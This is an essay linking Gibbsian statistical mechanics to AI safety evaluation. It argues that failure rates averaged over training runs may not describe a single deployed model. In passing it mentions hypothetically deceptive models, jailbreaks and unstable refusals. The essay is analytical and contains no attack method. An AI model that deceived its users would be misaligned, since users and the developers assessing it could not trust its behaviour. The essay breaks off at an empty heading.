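# Gibbs ensembles and the single deployed AI system: what probabilities over training runs say about one model

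## What is a Gibbs ensemble, and what is its counterpart for an AI system?

A Gibbs ensemble is an imagined collection of systems of the same kind in different states, with a distribution that gives the share of the collection in each state. Physicists use ensembles to calculate the pressure or energy of bodies whose microscopic state nobody could record. For Gibbs, a probability is a share of the collection. If 1% of the imagined systems have some property, and all we know about a system is that it belongs to the collection, then the probability that it has the property is 1%.

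Machine learning offers a similar collection. A developer who trains a language model chooses the data, the design and the settings, then runs a procedure that includes random elements. With different random numbers, the same procedure would have produced a somewhat different model. We can therefore consider all the models that might have resulted, and the share of them that would, for example, lie to their users. But the developer deploys only one of them, and the problem is how much users can learn about that model from a probability over all the possible ones. Physicists have had to justify the same step, from an imagined group to a single body, ever since Gibbs.

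### Gibbs's definition

Ordinary mechanics follows one system through time from a known starting condition. In *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics*, the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs (1902) instead imagined a great number of independent systems, identical in nature but differing in "phase", his word for the positions and velocities of all their parts at one instant. He asked how these systems are distributed over the possible phases and how that distribution changes. Gibbs thought that Ludwig Boltzmann had perhaps been the first to consider such a collection explicitly, in 1871, and he took the word "statistical" for inquiries of this sort from James Clerk Maxwell.

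For a gas of n molecules a phase consists of 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. A single point in a space of 6n dimensions thus represents an entire gas, and the ensemble is a cloud of such points. Let D be the density of the cloud at a given phase and N the total number of systems. Gibbs called the ratio P = D/N the coefficient of probability. Summing P over a region gives the fraction of systems whose phase lies in that region, and Gibbs equated this fraction with the probability that "an unspecified system of the ensemble" lies there. To obtain the ensemble average of a quantity f, one multiplies its value at each phase x by P at that phase and sums over all phases:

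⟨f⟩ = ∫ f(x) P(x) dx

The right P depends on the physical situation. For a body in contact with a heat bath at a fixed temperature, physicists use Gibbs's canonical distribution, in which P falls exponentially as the energy of the phase rises. For an isolated body they use the microcanonical distribution, in which every member has the same energy.

The members of an ensemble are imaginary copies of an entire system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) warns against confusing them with a system's molecules, because the copies do not interact and do not exist anywhere in space or time. Erwin Schrödinger called them "mental copies". A litre of air, for example, holds more than 10²² molecules, which collide and exchange energy. The ensemble for that litre is an infinite collection of whole litres. Picking a member at random means picking one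 complete litre of air, like drawing a ball from an urn.

Gibbs described a real body by way of an imaginary ensemble because an experimenter never knows the body's exact state. He thought the simplest and most accurate way to express what the experimenter does know is to call the body "one taken at random from a great number (ensemble) of bodies" that are completely described. This description concerns the experimenter's knowledge at least as much as the body. Frigg and Werndl (2018) pointed out in *Can Somebody Please Say What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says?* that the theory yields statements about ensembles, while the laboratory contains a single system. Textbooks usually connect the two with the averaging principle, the rule that a measurement on one system in equilibrium yields the ensemble average, but this rule holds only under certain conditions.

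### From a recipe to an output

A language model is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Training sets the weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment across a huge body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "post-training" for techniques that developers apply after this initial training, for instance to refine a model for specific tasks. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests mostly at this stage.

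Both stages use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) isolated the seed's effect on pretraining. They took an existing family of small language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and pretrained each size again with nine new seeds, for a total of fifty runs including the five originals. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the training data, and the rest of the recipe stayed the same. Two runs with the same seed may still diverge, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently.

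Between the developer's plan and a sentence on a user's screen, then, lies a series of draws, each made inside the one before it:

1. The training recipe: data, architecture, settings and procedure. Here the developer chooses and nothing is random yet.
2. The pretraining run, one execution of the first stage, which yields a base model.
3. The post-training run, which starts from that base model with a seed of its own and yields the final weights.
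4. The input, which a user or a tester supplies.
5. The output, which the computer samples from the model's probabilities.

Because the third draw is nested in the second, one base model can have many post-trained descendants. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that MultiBERTs, a suite of language models, has this structure, with several fine-tuning seeds under each pretraining seed. A developer who reports having "retrained" a model may have repeated both stages or, at far lower cost, only the last. Repeating only the last stage gives no information about what another pretraining run would have produced.

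The fifth draw depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the computer always takes the most probable next fragment (greedy decoding). At temperature 1 it draws fragments in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), answers to one prompt sometimes flipped between refusing and complying, with a mean flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives one mechanism for variation at temperature 0. A server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order of additions. This can reverse a near-tie between two fragments, and the answer diverges from there. With greedy decoding and fixed prompts, 12% to 58% of answers came back identical to the last byte, depending on the model, but the verdict on whether the model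 had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

Experiments can separate the randomness of training from the randomness of generation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five models for each pairing of a base model with a dataset, using the same data and settings but different seeds. It attributed any spread in harmfulness at temperature 0 to the training seed, which is very nearly right, though the batch effect can add a little variation. At temperature 0.7, the randomness of training and of generation compounded. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which studied image generators, has a cleaner design. It trained five models on each of two datasets, had every model generate 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, and measured the rate of unsafe images for each combination of model and seed. The larger source of variance differed between the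 datasets. On the first, the training seed accounted for 6% of the variance and the generation seed for 50%. On the second, the training seed alone accounted for 55%, mostly because two of the five models had lower rates of unsafe images than the other three.

The counterpart of Gibbs's ensemble for an AI system is the population of runs, meaning all the models that a recipe could have produced, weighted by how likely each is. Each member is a complete model with its final weights. A thousand answers from one model all come from a single member, so they are not a sample of this population, just as a thousand readings from one flask are not a sample of flasks. Frigg and Werndl distinguish two usages in physics, one in which the ensemble is a particular distribution and one in which it is a bare collection that can take on different distributions. The population of runs follows the first usage,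 so changing the recipe produces a different population.

The analogy between Gibbs's ensemble and a set of trained networks is imperfect in at least two ways. Gibbs's copies are purely imaginary, but a developer with enough money can train some of the other models and test them. A gas also keeps changing state during an experiment, whereas a deployed model's weights stay fixed after training.

### Two statements about failure

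Here "failure" means some definite behaviour, such as giving a user instructions for making a poison. We write θ for a full set of weights and p(θ) for the failure rate of the model with those weights, which is the share of uses, over a stated distribution of inputs, in which the model shows the behaviour. This rate averages over the fourth and fifth draws with the weights fixed. The deployed model has weights θ*. Its surrounding prompts, tools and filters also affect the rate, so we assume they are the same throughout. The population average, E[p(θ)], is the mean of p(θ) over all the models in the population of runs, so it averages over the second and third draws as well.

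"This model fails in 1% of uses" describes a particular model with fixed weights and means that p(θ*) = 0.01. "A model trained this way fails, on average, in 1% of uses" sounds similar, but it describes a training recipe and means that E[p(θ)] = 0.01.

The distinction is well known in statistics. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) contrasts the risk of a fitted model with the risk of the algorithm that produced it. The model's risk is its expected loss on a new data point, and the algorithm's risk is the mean of that quantity over everything random in the fitting. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the model's risk has the form of p(θ) and the algorithm's risk has the form of E[p(θ)]. However, the paper averages over new draws of the training data as well as the seed, whereas a training recipe as defined here includes its data,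 so E[p(θ)] keeps the data fixed.

Luo and Barber also found that the algorithm's risk is much harder to evaluate than the fitted model's. Anyone with enough held-out data can measure the fitted model's risk. But Luo and Barber proved that if a test of the algorithm's risk can only run the algorithm and look at the results, it has little power unless the available data are many times larger than the training set in question. Assuming that the algorithm is stable helped only in the extreme case where it returns practically the same model every time.

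Even people who measure carefully can easily confuse the two. In cross-validation, a standard procedure, the analyst repeatedly holds out part of the data, fits a model to the rest and scores it on the held-out part. Many users take the result as an estimate of the error of the particular model they have fitted. *Cross-validation* (2021) proves that, for linear models, the procedure instead estimates the average error over many training sets, and *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) describes cross-validation as evaluating a modelling strategy.

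The opposite mistake, drawing a conclusion about a training recipe from one model, is at least as common. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) demonstrated it in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, they trained 100,000 networks with the same code and configuration, split them into two groups as if they came from different methods, and compared pairs across the groups. Since both groups came from the same method, a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 5% of pairs. It found one in 10.72% to 34.48%, depending on the task. Reimers and Gurevych did not consider the test faulty. The two models in such a pair probably did differ, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that one method was better.

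The usual error bar on a test score does not account for this either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, which covers only the chance selection of questions. Fine-tuning the model again with new seeds, and changing nothing else, produced a spread between runs roughly twice as large. Adding questions reduces the uncertainty in measuring p(θ*), but it cannot remove the variation in p(θ) from one model to the next.

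### Populations A and B

An invented example shows how much a population's average failure rate can differ from the failure rate of a single model. In population A, every model fails in 1% of uses. In population B, one model in a hundred fails every time and the other ninety-nine never fail. The average failure rate is 1% in both populations. A developer picks one model at random and tests it in trials that each sample an input and an output independently of the other trials.

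| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate p(θ) | 1% for every model | 100% for one model in a hundred, 0% for the others |
| Population average E[p(θ)] | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of p(θ) between models | 0 | about 10 percentage points |
| Chance that the first trial is clean | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that 300 trials in a row are clean | about 5% | 99% |
| Failure rate of a model after one clean trial | 1% | 0% |
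| Failure rate of a model after 300 clean trials | 1% | 0% |

An untested model from either population has the same chance of failing on a single use, so an insurer covering that one use would charge the same premium for both. Over a million uses of the same model, the insurer would expect about 10,000 failures if the model came from population A. If it came from population B, there would be a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of a million.

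Testing also works differently in the two populations. In population B, a single clean trial shows that the model is not a bad one, because a bad model would have failed. In population A, every model fails in 1% of uses, so the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees such a streak has been lucky, and the model will still fail in 1% of uses.

Both conclusions assume that the tester knows which population the model came from. Suppose instead that the tester thinks A and B equally likely. A single trial has a 99% chance of being clean under either, so one clean result does not change the odds. After 300 clean trials on the same model, the odds favour B by about twenty to one. Spreading the 300 trials over 300 separately trained models, one trial each, would not help, because each trial would have a 1% chance of failure in both A and B. To tell the populations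 apart, the tester has to test at least one model more than once.

No real recipe is likely to match A or B exactly. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) gives a small measured example, a Turkish language model with 151 million weights whose released recipe was trained with three seeds on identical data. On the same test of 50 trials, the three models failed 3, 9 and 18 times. Chance could explain a gap of a few failures in 50 trials but hardly one of fifteen, so the three values of p(θ) almost certainly differ. The average measured failure rate is 20%, which is more than three times the first model's rate of 6% and not much more than half the third model's rate of 36%.

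## When does an average over an ensemble describe one physical system?

The average failure rate in population B was 1%, but no model in it had a rate near 1%. Yet physicists routinely use ensemble averages to calculate how a single body will behave, and the results agree well with experiment. They rely on the averaging principle: measuring a quantity f on one system in equilibrium gives the ensemble average ⟨f⟩. A system is in equilibrium when its pressure, temperature and other large-scale properties have stopped changing.

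Frigg and Werndl surveyed about thirty textbooks and found that roughly two thirds state the principle outright, while the others use it tacitly. The textbooks disagree about its standing. One calls it the primary assumption of statistical mechanics, another says that nobody has proved it in general, and Gibbs accepted it only for certain situations. Frigg and Werndl's later version, in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), reflects this disagreement. It says the principle holds "under condition C" but leaves C unspecified, because each attempt to justify the principle supplies a different condition.

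### Averages over time

Most textbooks fill it with ergodicity. Suppose we follow a single system from its starting state for an unlimited time and average f over its whole history:

f* = lim (1/τ) ∫ f(x(t)) dt, with the integral running from 0 to τ and τ growing without limit

A system is ergodic if this time average equals the ensemble average for every measurable quantity and almost all starting states. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of states. The justification starts from the fact that an instrument needs time to take a reading, so it registers the average of f over that time. Molecules move so fast that even a brief reading covers an enormous number of collisions, and we can treat its average as the infinite time average. In an ergodic system that average is ⟨f⟩, so the instrument shows ⟨f⟩.

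Frigg and Werndl collected several objections to this argument. An instrument that takes a second to respond does not necessarily report the average over that second. Even if it did, the ergodic theorem covers only infinite time averages, and finite ones can differ widely from these however long the measurement lasts. The argument also leaves unexplained how we ever observe change. If we remove a partition from a half-empty container, the gas spreads and a gauge shows the pressure falling. But an infinite time average is constant, so a gauge that displayed one would never move. A time average also need not be an equilibrium value, just as the average number of students at a university may be 8,345.458 even though the university never had that many.

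Many systems are not ergodic. A gas of hard balls probably is, but physicists expect that many fluids and solids are not, and for those the time average can differ from the ensemble average.

Aleksandr Khinchin tried to repair the time-average argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, by considering only systems with very many parts and only "sum functions", which add up one contribution from each particle. For these he showed that the time average equals the ensemble average over the largest part of the space of states. Khinchin himself thought sum functions were too narrow a class for realistic systems, and his approach still assumes that instruments measure averages over infinite time. Few specialists still defend the time-average argument. Wallace (2024), in *What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says*, disagreed with Frigg and Werndl on most things but also rejected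 it.

### Small fluctuations

A more promising account treats a measurement as a snapshot. If the system is in state x at the moment of measurement, the result is f(x), and a measurement a moment later may give something else. The difference between a result and the ensemble average is a fluctuation:

Δ(t) = f(x(t)) − ⟨f⟩

If large fluctuations are very improbable, we will almost always find a value of f close to ⟨f⟩, so the averaging principle holds to a good approximation. Condition C is now that fluctuations are small.

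For sums over many particles a short calculation shows why they are. Let each of N particles contribute an amount with mean m and standard deviation s, independently of the others. The mean of the total is Nm. Variances of independent amounts add up, so the variance of the total is Ns² and its standard deviation is s√N. The spread relative to the mean is therefore

s√N / (Nm) = (s/m) × 1/√N

The kinetic energy of a gas molecule has a standard deviation of about 0.8 times its mean. For the total energy of a hundred molecules, this ratio falls to about 8%, and for a litre of air, with its more than 10²² molecules, it is less than one part in 10¹¹. In such a body, Schrödinger wrote, the mean value, the most probable value and any value with a noticeable probability "all become the same thing". The ensemble average describes a single litre of air because nearly every litre in the ensemble has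 nearly the same energy.

The calculation assumes that f is a sum and that the contributions are nearly independent, and neither always holds. If f is +1 in half the members of an ensemble and −1 in the other half, for example, the average is 0 but every member deviates from it by 1. Frigg and Werndl list real models in which large fluctuations are more likely than small ones. This happens in the baker's gas, a simplified gas whose particles follow a rule of stretching and folding, for a suitably chosen f. It also happens in the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, when the model is finite and f is its internal energy, and in the six-vertex model, a lattice model used for ice-like crystals. In the Ising and six-vertex models, it happens only at certain temperatures. Frigg and Werndl know of no general theorem that determines when small fluctuations are more likely than large ones, so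 a physicist has to check each case.

### Systems that cannot leave their region

A more important weakness of the fluctuation account for our purposes is that it assumes P, the ensemble's distribution, gives the right probabilities for the single system we are studying. That assumption can fail if the system has a conserved quantity, one that keeps its value as the system evolves.

The usual ensemble for an isolated body accounts for the conservation of energy, but other quantities may also be conserved. Suppose one of them divides the available states into a left half and a right half, with no path between them, and P is spread evenly over both. Then P gives a probability of ½ to finding the system in the left half, but a system stays in the half where it starts, so it spends either all of its time in the left half or none. If f takes some of its values only in the right half, P assigns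 a probability to fluctuations that a system in the left half will never show.

A referee suggested to Frigg and Werndl that the problem could easily be fixed by restricting P to the region the system is in. They replied that physicists do not do this, mainly because they usually do not know what the regions are. Some regions also have zero volume, and restricting P to one of those gives no meaningful result.

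Ergodicity would solve the problem by ruling out such regions, but we only need being trapped to make no difference to the quantity f that we are measuring. Frigg and Werndl call this the masking condition, which requires the values of f to have the same distribution in every region where the system can be trapped. For example, suppose a sealed partition divides a box of gas at uniform temperature. A molecule can never change sides, but its speed has the same distribution on both sides, so we can ignore the partition when measuring speed, though not when measuring position. Whether masking holds therefore depends on both the quantity and the system's dynamics, and every non-ergodic system has some quantities that violate it.

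We could also avoid the problem by taking Gibbs's image of random selection literally. If every measurement drew a fresh system from the ensemble, like a ball from an urn, P would be right by definition, and no system would be kept long enough for its trapping to matter. But in a laboratory we measure the same flask repeatedly. The physicist Charles Kittel defended the urn image by suggesting that complex systems randomise themselves between measurements if we wait longer than the relaxation time, the time a disturbance takes to die out. Complete randomisation requires mixing, a stricter property than ergodicity, and even a mixing system randomises completely only in infinite time.

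A weaker condition is again sufficient. A system is f-independent if the expected value of f converges to the ensemble average over time, regardless of what was known about the earlier state. Measurements of f taken far enough apart are then independent of each other. In practice, approximate independence is enough. But it fails when measurements are separated by less than the relaxation time, as they are when physicists measure relaxation times.

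Frigg and Werndl conclude that P correctly describes how one system fluctuates over time only if masking or f-independence holds, at least approximately. They add that neither can be assumed.

### The Kac ring

Their best example of a failure is a toy model that the mathematician Mark Kac introduced in the 1950s. N spins sit at equal distances around a circle, each pointing up or down. Some of the gaps between neighbouring positions contain a fixed "flipper". At every step, each spin moves one position clockwise and turns over if it passes a flipper.

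With N spins there are 2ᴺ arrangements, and the natural ensemble gives them all the same probability. But a single ring visits hardly any of them. After N steps, every spin has gone around the circle and passed every flipper once. An even number of flippers returns each spin to its original direction, while an odd number reverses them all, so the ring needs another N steps to return to its start. A ring with 10,000 spins therefore goes through at most 20,000 of roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ arrangements before repeating. The arrangements divide into a huge number of separate cycles, and each ring stays in one of them.

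Lavis (2007), in *Boltzmann, Gibbs and the Concept of Equilibrium*, simulated such a ring with 509 flippers in random places. He started it far from equilibrium, with 9,993 of the 10,000 spins pointing up. In 99.999% of all arrangements, the number of up spins lies between 4,779 and 5,221. If the ring were ergodic, it should have spent almost all its time in that band, but it was there for only 4,658 of 10,000 steps. The long-run fraction is the same, because with an odd number of flippers the next 10,000 steps repeat the first with up and down exchanged, and then the whole cycle starts again.

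Let f be 1 when the ring is inside the band and 0 when it is outside. This f clearly violates the masking condition, but other quantities on the same cycle come much closer to satisfying it. Lavis also calculated the ring's entropy per spin, which depends on how many arrangements share the current number of up spins. The ensemble average was 0.6926 and the average over the simulated cycle was about 0.6869, a difference of less than 1%. So in the same run, the ensemble average was far from the actual time in the band but close to the actual mean entropy. When Lavis put the flippers at every tenth position instead of scattering them, the set of arrangements and the ensemble average stayed the same, but the entropy's shortfall from its maximum rose from under 1% to 29%.

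Rings rarely behave this badly. Lavis showed that averaging over each cycle, and then over all cycles weighted by their size, gives the ensemble average. Over all cycles together, rings spend only 0.001% of their time outside the band, so cycles that spend 53% of their time outside can contain no more than about two in every 100,000 arrangements. Lavis's starting state was extremely unusual, and he expected atypical behaviour to be possible but rare.

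*A rigourous demonstration of the validity of Boltzmann's scenario* (2017) supports him on this. It proved that typical individual Kac rings approach equilibrium, with estimates of the probabilities and time scales that are exponential in the number of spins. Some exceptions always remain, though. *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?* (2016), which uses colours in place of up and down, describes rings that alternate for ever between all white and all black, for example when all spins start alike and there is a flipper in every gap.

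I therefore read the 46.58% as proof that a single member can differ drastically from its ensemble, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

Frigg and Werndl are cautious about it too, since explicit results exist only for simple systems like the Kac ring. They also note that over periods shorter than the relaxation time, the averaging principle still gives the right values in the Kac ring even though both masking and f-independence fail. The two conditions therefore support one justification of the principle, but the principle can work where that justification doesn't apply.

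### Wallace's reply

Wallace thinks Frigg and Werndl expect more from the theory than it is meant to provide. He defends what they call bare probabilism. On this view, assigning the distribution P to a system means saying how probable each of that single system's states is, and the theory consists entirely of such statements. Picturing many copies of the system is optional.

Frigg and Werndl had objected that this disconnects the theory from thermodynamics, since an ensemble can be in equilibrium, meaning that P no longer changes, while some of its members are far from equilibrium. Wallace answers that physicists now understand thermodynamics statistically. The "energy" in its laws is an expected energy, and a body is in equilibrium when the expected values of its large-scale properties have stopped changing. On his reading, the averaging principle is true almost by definition. Definite claims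 about an individual body follow only approximately, with high probability, and only for large enough systems, because of the same arithmetic that produced 1/√N.

His evidence comes largely from research on very small systems. A well-known example is an equation that Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997:

⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩ = exp(−ΔF/kT)

Here W is the work done on a system in one run of an experiment, ΔF is the change in its free energy (the part of its energy available for work), T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the system is a single strand of DNA, W differs from run to run, and the equation describes an average over runs and would make no sense as a claim about each one. Wallace also quotes Richard Tolman, who warned in 1938 that the results of statistical mechanics are "true on the average for the systems in an appropriately chosen ensemble", but need not be precisely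 true in any individual case.

As for trapped systems, Wallace accepts the facts and denies that they count against the theory. P gives the probabilities for one measurement. For a series of measurements on the same system we also need to know how the results are correlated, and the theory lets us calculate this. For a quantity O, the correlation between its value now and its value after a time t is

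C(t) = ⟨O(t)O(0)⟩ − ⟨O(t)⟩⟨O(0)⟩

If C(t) falls to zero within some time, measurements spaced at least that far apart will follow P, as if we had drawn a new system each time, but they will not if C(t) stays large. Once we have measured O and found the value o, we should use P conditional on O = o, rather than P, for later measurements.

The first of Wallace's two examples is a single oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, that comes to equilibrium with its surroundings and is then isolated. P correctly gives the probabilities for its position and momentum at any one time. But after we measure both once, we can calculate every later value.

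His other example is a ferromagnet, heated well above the temperature at which it loses its magnetism and then left to cool. Under P, the field at a given point in the magnet has non-zero strength and a random direction. The average field vector over the ensemble is therefore zero, although no magnet in the ensemble has a field of zero. If we measure the direction in one magnet and measure it again later, we will almost always get the same result, so we need to measure many magnets, once each, to find out how the directions are distributed.

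Frigg and Werndl had anticipated this proposal and doubted that it would work. Measurements on many copies reveal P only if the preparation produces copies in the proportions that P describes, and they saw no reason to expect it to. Different procedures may produce different distributions, and letting each copy run for a while before measuring it removes these differences only if the system is mixing. Wallace replies that P was meant only for systems prepared in a suitable way. The cooled magnets qualify because they reached equilibrium quickly while they were hot. Magnets that he magnetised and gave to a toddler probably would not qualify, because she might line them up.

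This answers the objection for a physicist who controls the preparation. But P is a good guide to a magnet's direction only if we know the magnet's history, and we can't learn that history from P.

Hidden conserved quantities remain difficult on either view. Wallace treats them as part of the general problem of showing that systems reach equilibrium, which physicists have mostly handled with plausible arguments instead of proofs. He sees progress on this problem, mainly in quantum physics, and thinks the rival approach descended from Boltzmann faces it too.

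The two sides agree that repeated measurements of a trapped system would not reveal the ensemble's distribution. They disagree about whether this is a defect in the usual interpretation of the theory. Wallace's interpretation implies that, for one particular system, the ensemble gives a correct forecast for the first measurement, and every result after that changes the forecast.

### Self-averaging

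The field strength in Wallace's example should be nearly the same in every large magnet, while the direction differs from one magnet to another. Physicists who study disordered materials use a criterion to distinguish such quantities. In a disordered magnet, some atoms are missing or some bonds are stronger than others, at random. This disorder is frozen in, so each sample keeps its own pattern.

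Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, described how to measure its effect. Prepare many samples of the same size l. In each one, average the quantity X over a time long enough for the fluctuations from heat to cancel out. Then see how much these averages differ between samples. Writing [X] for the mean over samples and V for the variance between them, X is self-averaging if

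R = V / [X]² → 0 as l → ∞

One very large sample can represent the ensemble if R goes to zero, but no single sample can, however large, if R approaches a nonzero constant.

The usual argument for self-averaging resembles the calculation for a gas. We can divide a large sample into n blocks, each with its own disorder. If the blocks hardly influence one another, the value of X for the sample is an average over n independent values, and R falls as 1/n. Doubling each side of a three-dimensional sample gives eight times as many blocks and cuts R to an eighth.

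The argument fails at the critical temperature, where the magnet is on the verge of ordering and distant parts of it become correlated. Wiseman and Domany simulated two-dimensional magnets up to 256 sites across. Far from the critical temperature, every quantity they examined was self-averaging. At the critical temperature, their results indicated that the magnetisation and the susceptibility (how strongly the magnetisation responds to a small external field) were not self-averaging. The energy was still self-averaging, but its R fell more slowly than 1/n.

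In a later paper, *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling* (1998), Wiseman and Domany found the same failure in a three-dimensional magnet with missing atoms. R settled at the same constant regardless of how many atoms were missing. According to *Rugged free-energy landscapes in disordered spin systems* (2011), spin glasses, which are magnets whose bonds pull the spins in conflicting directions, lack self-averaging throughout their ordered phase, not just at one temperature.

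The 1998 paper also shows that the size of the fluctuations between samples can depend strongly on the exact quantity compared. Each finite sample's susceptibility peaks at a slightly different temperature. Wiseman and Domany found that the fluctuations were smaller by a factor of 70 when they compared peak values than when they compared susceptibilities at one common temperature.

### Fixed weights as a conserved quantity

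None of these works discusses trained networks, so applying their results to a deployed model is an inference. Because the model's weights stay fixed, they act like a conserved quantity, and each possible set of weights defines a region that the model can never leave.

A deployed model randomises very well within its region. If it keeps no memory between conversations, each conversation is an independent draw, so the relaxation time is one conversation. But the model never moves to another region. Training another model is the closest equivalent to heating the magnet and letting it cool again.

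Wallace's correlation formula makes this precise. Pick a model at random from the population of runs and test it twice, with independent inputs and outputs. Let O be 1 if the model fails a trial and 0 if it does not. A model with failure rate p(θ) fails both trials with probability p(θ)², so the correlation between the trials is

C = E[p(θ)²] − E[p(θ)]²

The covariance between two trials of the same model equals the variance of p(θ) between runs. It does not decay with separation, so it is the same for the first and second trials as for the first and millionth. It is 0 in population A and 0.0099 in population B. In population B it equals the entire variance of a single trial, so the first result determines all the others.

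A tester with only one model cannot measure C. More trials give a better estimate of p(θ*), but p(θ*) is a single draw from the distribution of failure rates, and a single draw does not show how wide the distribution is. In the earlier example, 300 clean trials on one model favoured B over A, but this was evidence about the width only because the tester had ruled out every other population. Suppose the tester also considers a third population, in which no model ever fails. The 300 clean trials fit it slightly better than they fit B, although failure rates vary between models in B and not at all in the third population.

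Under the masking condition, a quantity has the same distribution in every run, so it does not matter which run produced the deployed model. The population average describes that model as well as any other. If the quantity is only nearly the same in every run, the average is approximately right, with an error that depends on the between-run variance. For any distribution of failure rates across runs, at most one model in nine can have a failure rate more than three standard deviations from the population average.

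Even if we don't know the variance, the average still puts a weak limit on how many models can be bad, for the same reason that very few arrangements of the Kac ring can lie on bad cycles. If the average failure rate across the population is 1%, at most 2% of the models can fail in half or more of their uses. Population B comes fairly close to this limit, since 1% of its models fail every time. We can't tell from this limit whether the model we have is one of the bad ones.

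Frigg and Werndl rejected restricting P to the system's own region because physicists rarely know what that region is. A developer, however, has the weights and can restrict attention to θ* by testing the deployed model itself.

The block argument gives no reason to expect failure rates to be self-averaging, so the differences between runs may not disappear as models grow. The argument needs parts that hardly influence one another, and training adjusts all the weights of a network together. A score averaged over thousands of varied questions may well differ less from run to run than the rate of one specific behaviour, because it looks more like a sum over independent parts. But if a change of seed shifts the answers to many questions in the same direction, the score will vary too, just as the magnetisation does when distant parts of a magnet are correlated.

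## Can a probability defined over a group belong to one member?

Wallace interprets an ensemble as giving the probabilities of a single system's states, but some statisticians and philosophers deny that a single case has a probability. Their examples are coins, patients and prisoners, so applying their arguments to a trained model is an inference.

The sentence "this model has a 1% chance of being deceptive" could mean that the model deceives its users in 1% of conversations, which is a claim about p(θ*). It could also treat deceptiveness as a fixed feature of the model, like the defect in one of every hundred models in population B. In that case, training has already determined whether the model is deceptive, even if nobody knows. The 1% is then a share of the population of runs, and it is unclear how that share applies to the deployed model. I use the sentence in this second sense from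 here on.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) calls a theory of probability "groupist" if it treats probability as an attribute of groups and "individualist" if it attaches probability to single cases. He also distinguishes two directions of inference. We can start from group frequencies and try to derive a risk for one member, or start from individual probabilities and ask what they imply about group frequencies.

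### Frequencies

The mathematician Richard von Mises held the strictest version of the view that probabilities belong only to groups. He defined probability as the limit that an attribute's relative frequency approaches in a very long sequence of similar events. An insurer can therefore speak of the probability of death before 80 among 40-year-old non-smokers. But von Mises wrote in 1928 that the phrase "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to one person, however much we know about that person's health. On his theory, it is also meaningless to say that a single deployed model has a 1% probability of being deceptive. The developer can say only that 1% of the models in a long series of training runs are deceptive.

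Developers rarely produce such a series, but hypothetical frequentism allows an imagined one. On this view, an attribute has probability p in a class if its relative frequency would approach p in an infinite version of the class. The 1% would then mean that if the developer kept retraining the model forever, the share of deceptive models would approach 1%.

The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against this definition, and at least three of them apply to imagined retraining:

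- Nobody can observe what would have happened in an infinite sequence, and there may be no fact about it. A fair coin could land heads every time for ever.
- The limit depends on the order of the sequence. Given infinitely many honest and infinitely many deceptive models, we can put one deceptive model after every 99 honest ones and get a limit of 1%. If we alternate the same models, the limit is 50%.
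- It is unclear what "identically prepared" repetitions are. If two training runs were identical in every detail, including the seed and the rounding, they would produce the same model. Someone has to decide which details may vary.

A training recipe avoids some of these difficulties. If all the randomness comes from a 32-bit seed, there are about 4.3 billion possible runs, and the share that produce a deceptive model is an ordinary fraction, which doesn't require an infinite sequence or an order. Dawid calls a share of a finite collection an "enumerative probability". It is still a groupist notion, though, and von Mises's objection to applying it to one member remains.

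Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, agrees that we should not take the infinite sequence seriously, but defends using its limit. The ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows. Zero describes this ratio well for very large spheres, even though there is no infinite sphere. In the same way, Steeger argues, a probability is a limiting value that approximates how often an attribute actually occurs in a finite class, within a chosen margin of error. With a margin of 0.05, for example, we can give a tossed coin a probability of ½ for heads, although research has found that coins land on the side they started on about 51% of the time. For a margin below 0.01 over a quarter of a million tosses, we would need a more detailed description.

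This deals with the objections about infinity and order, but Steeger's definition requires frequencies that actually occur and are roughly stable. If the developer has run a recipe only once, the share of deceptive models is either 0% or 100%, and there is no stable frequency for the 1% to approximate. Several hundred runs could produce a stable frequency, but the 1% would then describe those runs as a group.

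Dawid is sceptical of a more extreme use of imagined repetition. Suppose a weather model includes a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on one particular day. Some people would interpret this correlation as a frequency by averaging over hypothetical repetitions of the Earth's entire weather history. Dawid calls such a probability "metaphysical" and finds it "closer to science fiction than to real science". He says we can observe only one history, so we can make no practical use of the others except as a picture that helps people grasp a number.

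A developer can retrain a model with a new seed, so retraining is not metaphysical in this sense. But some estimates also average over choices the developer might have made differently, such as which data to collect or whom to hire. Nobody can check those estimates by rerunning the company's history.

### Propensities

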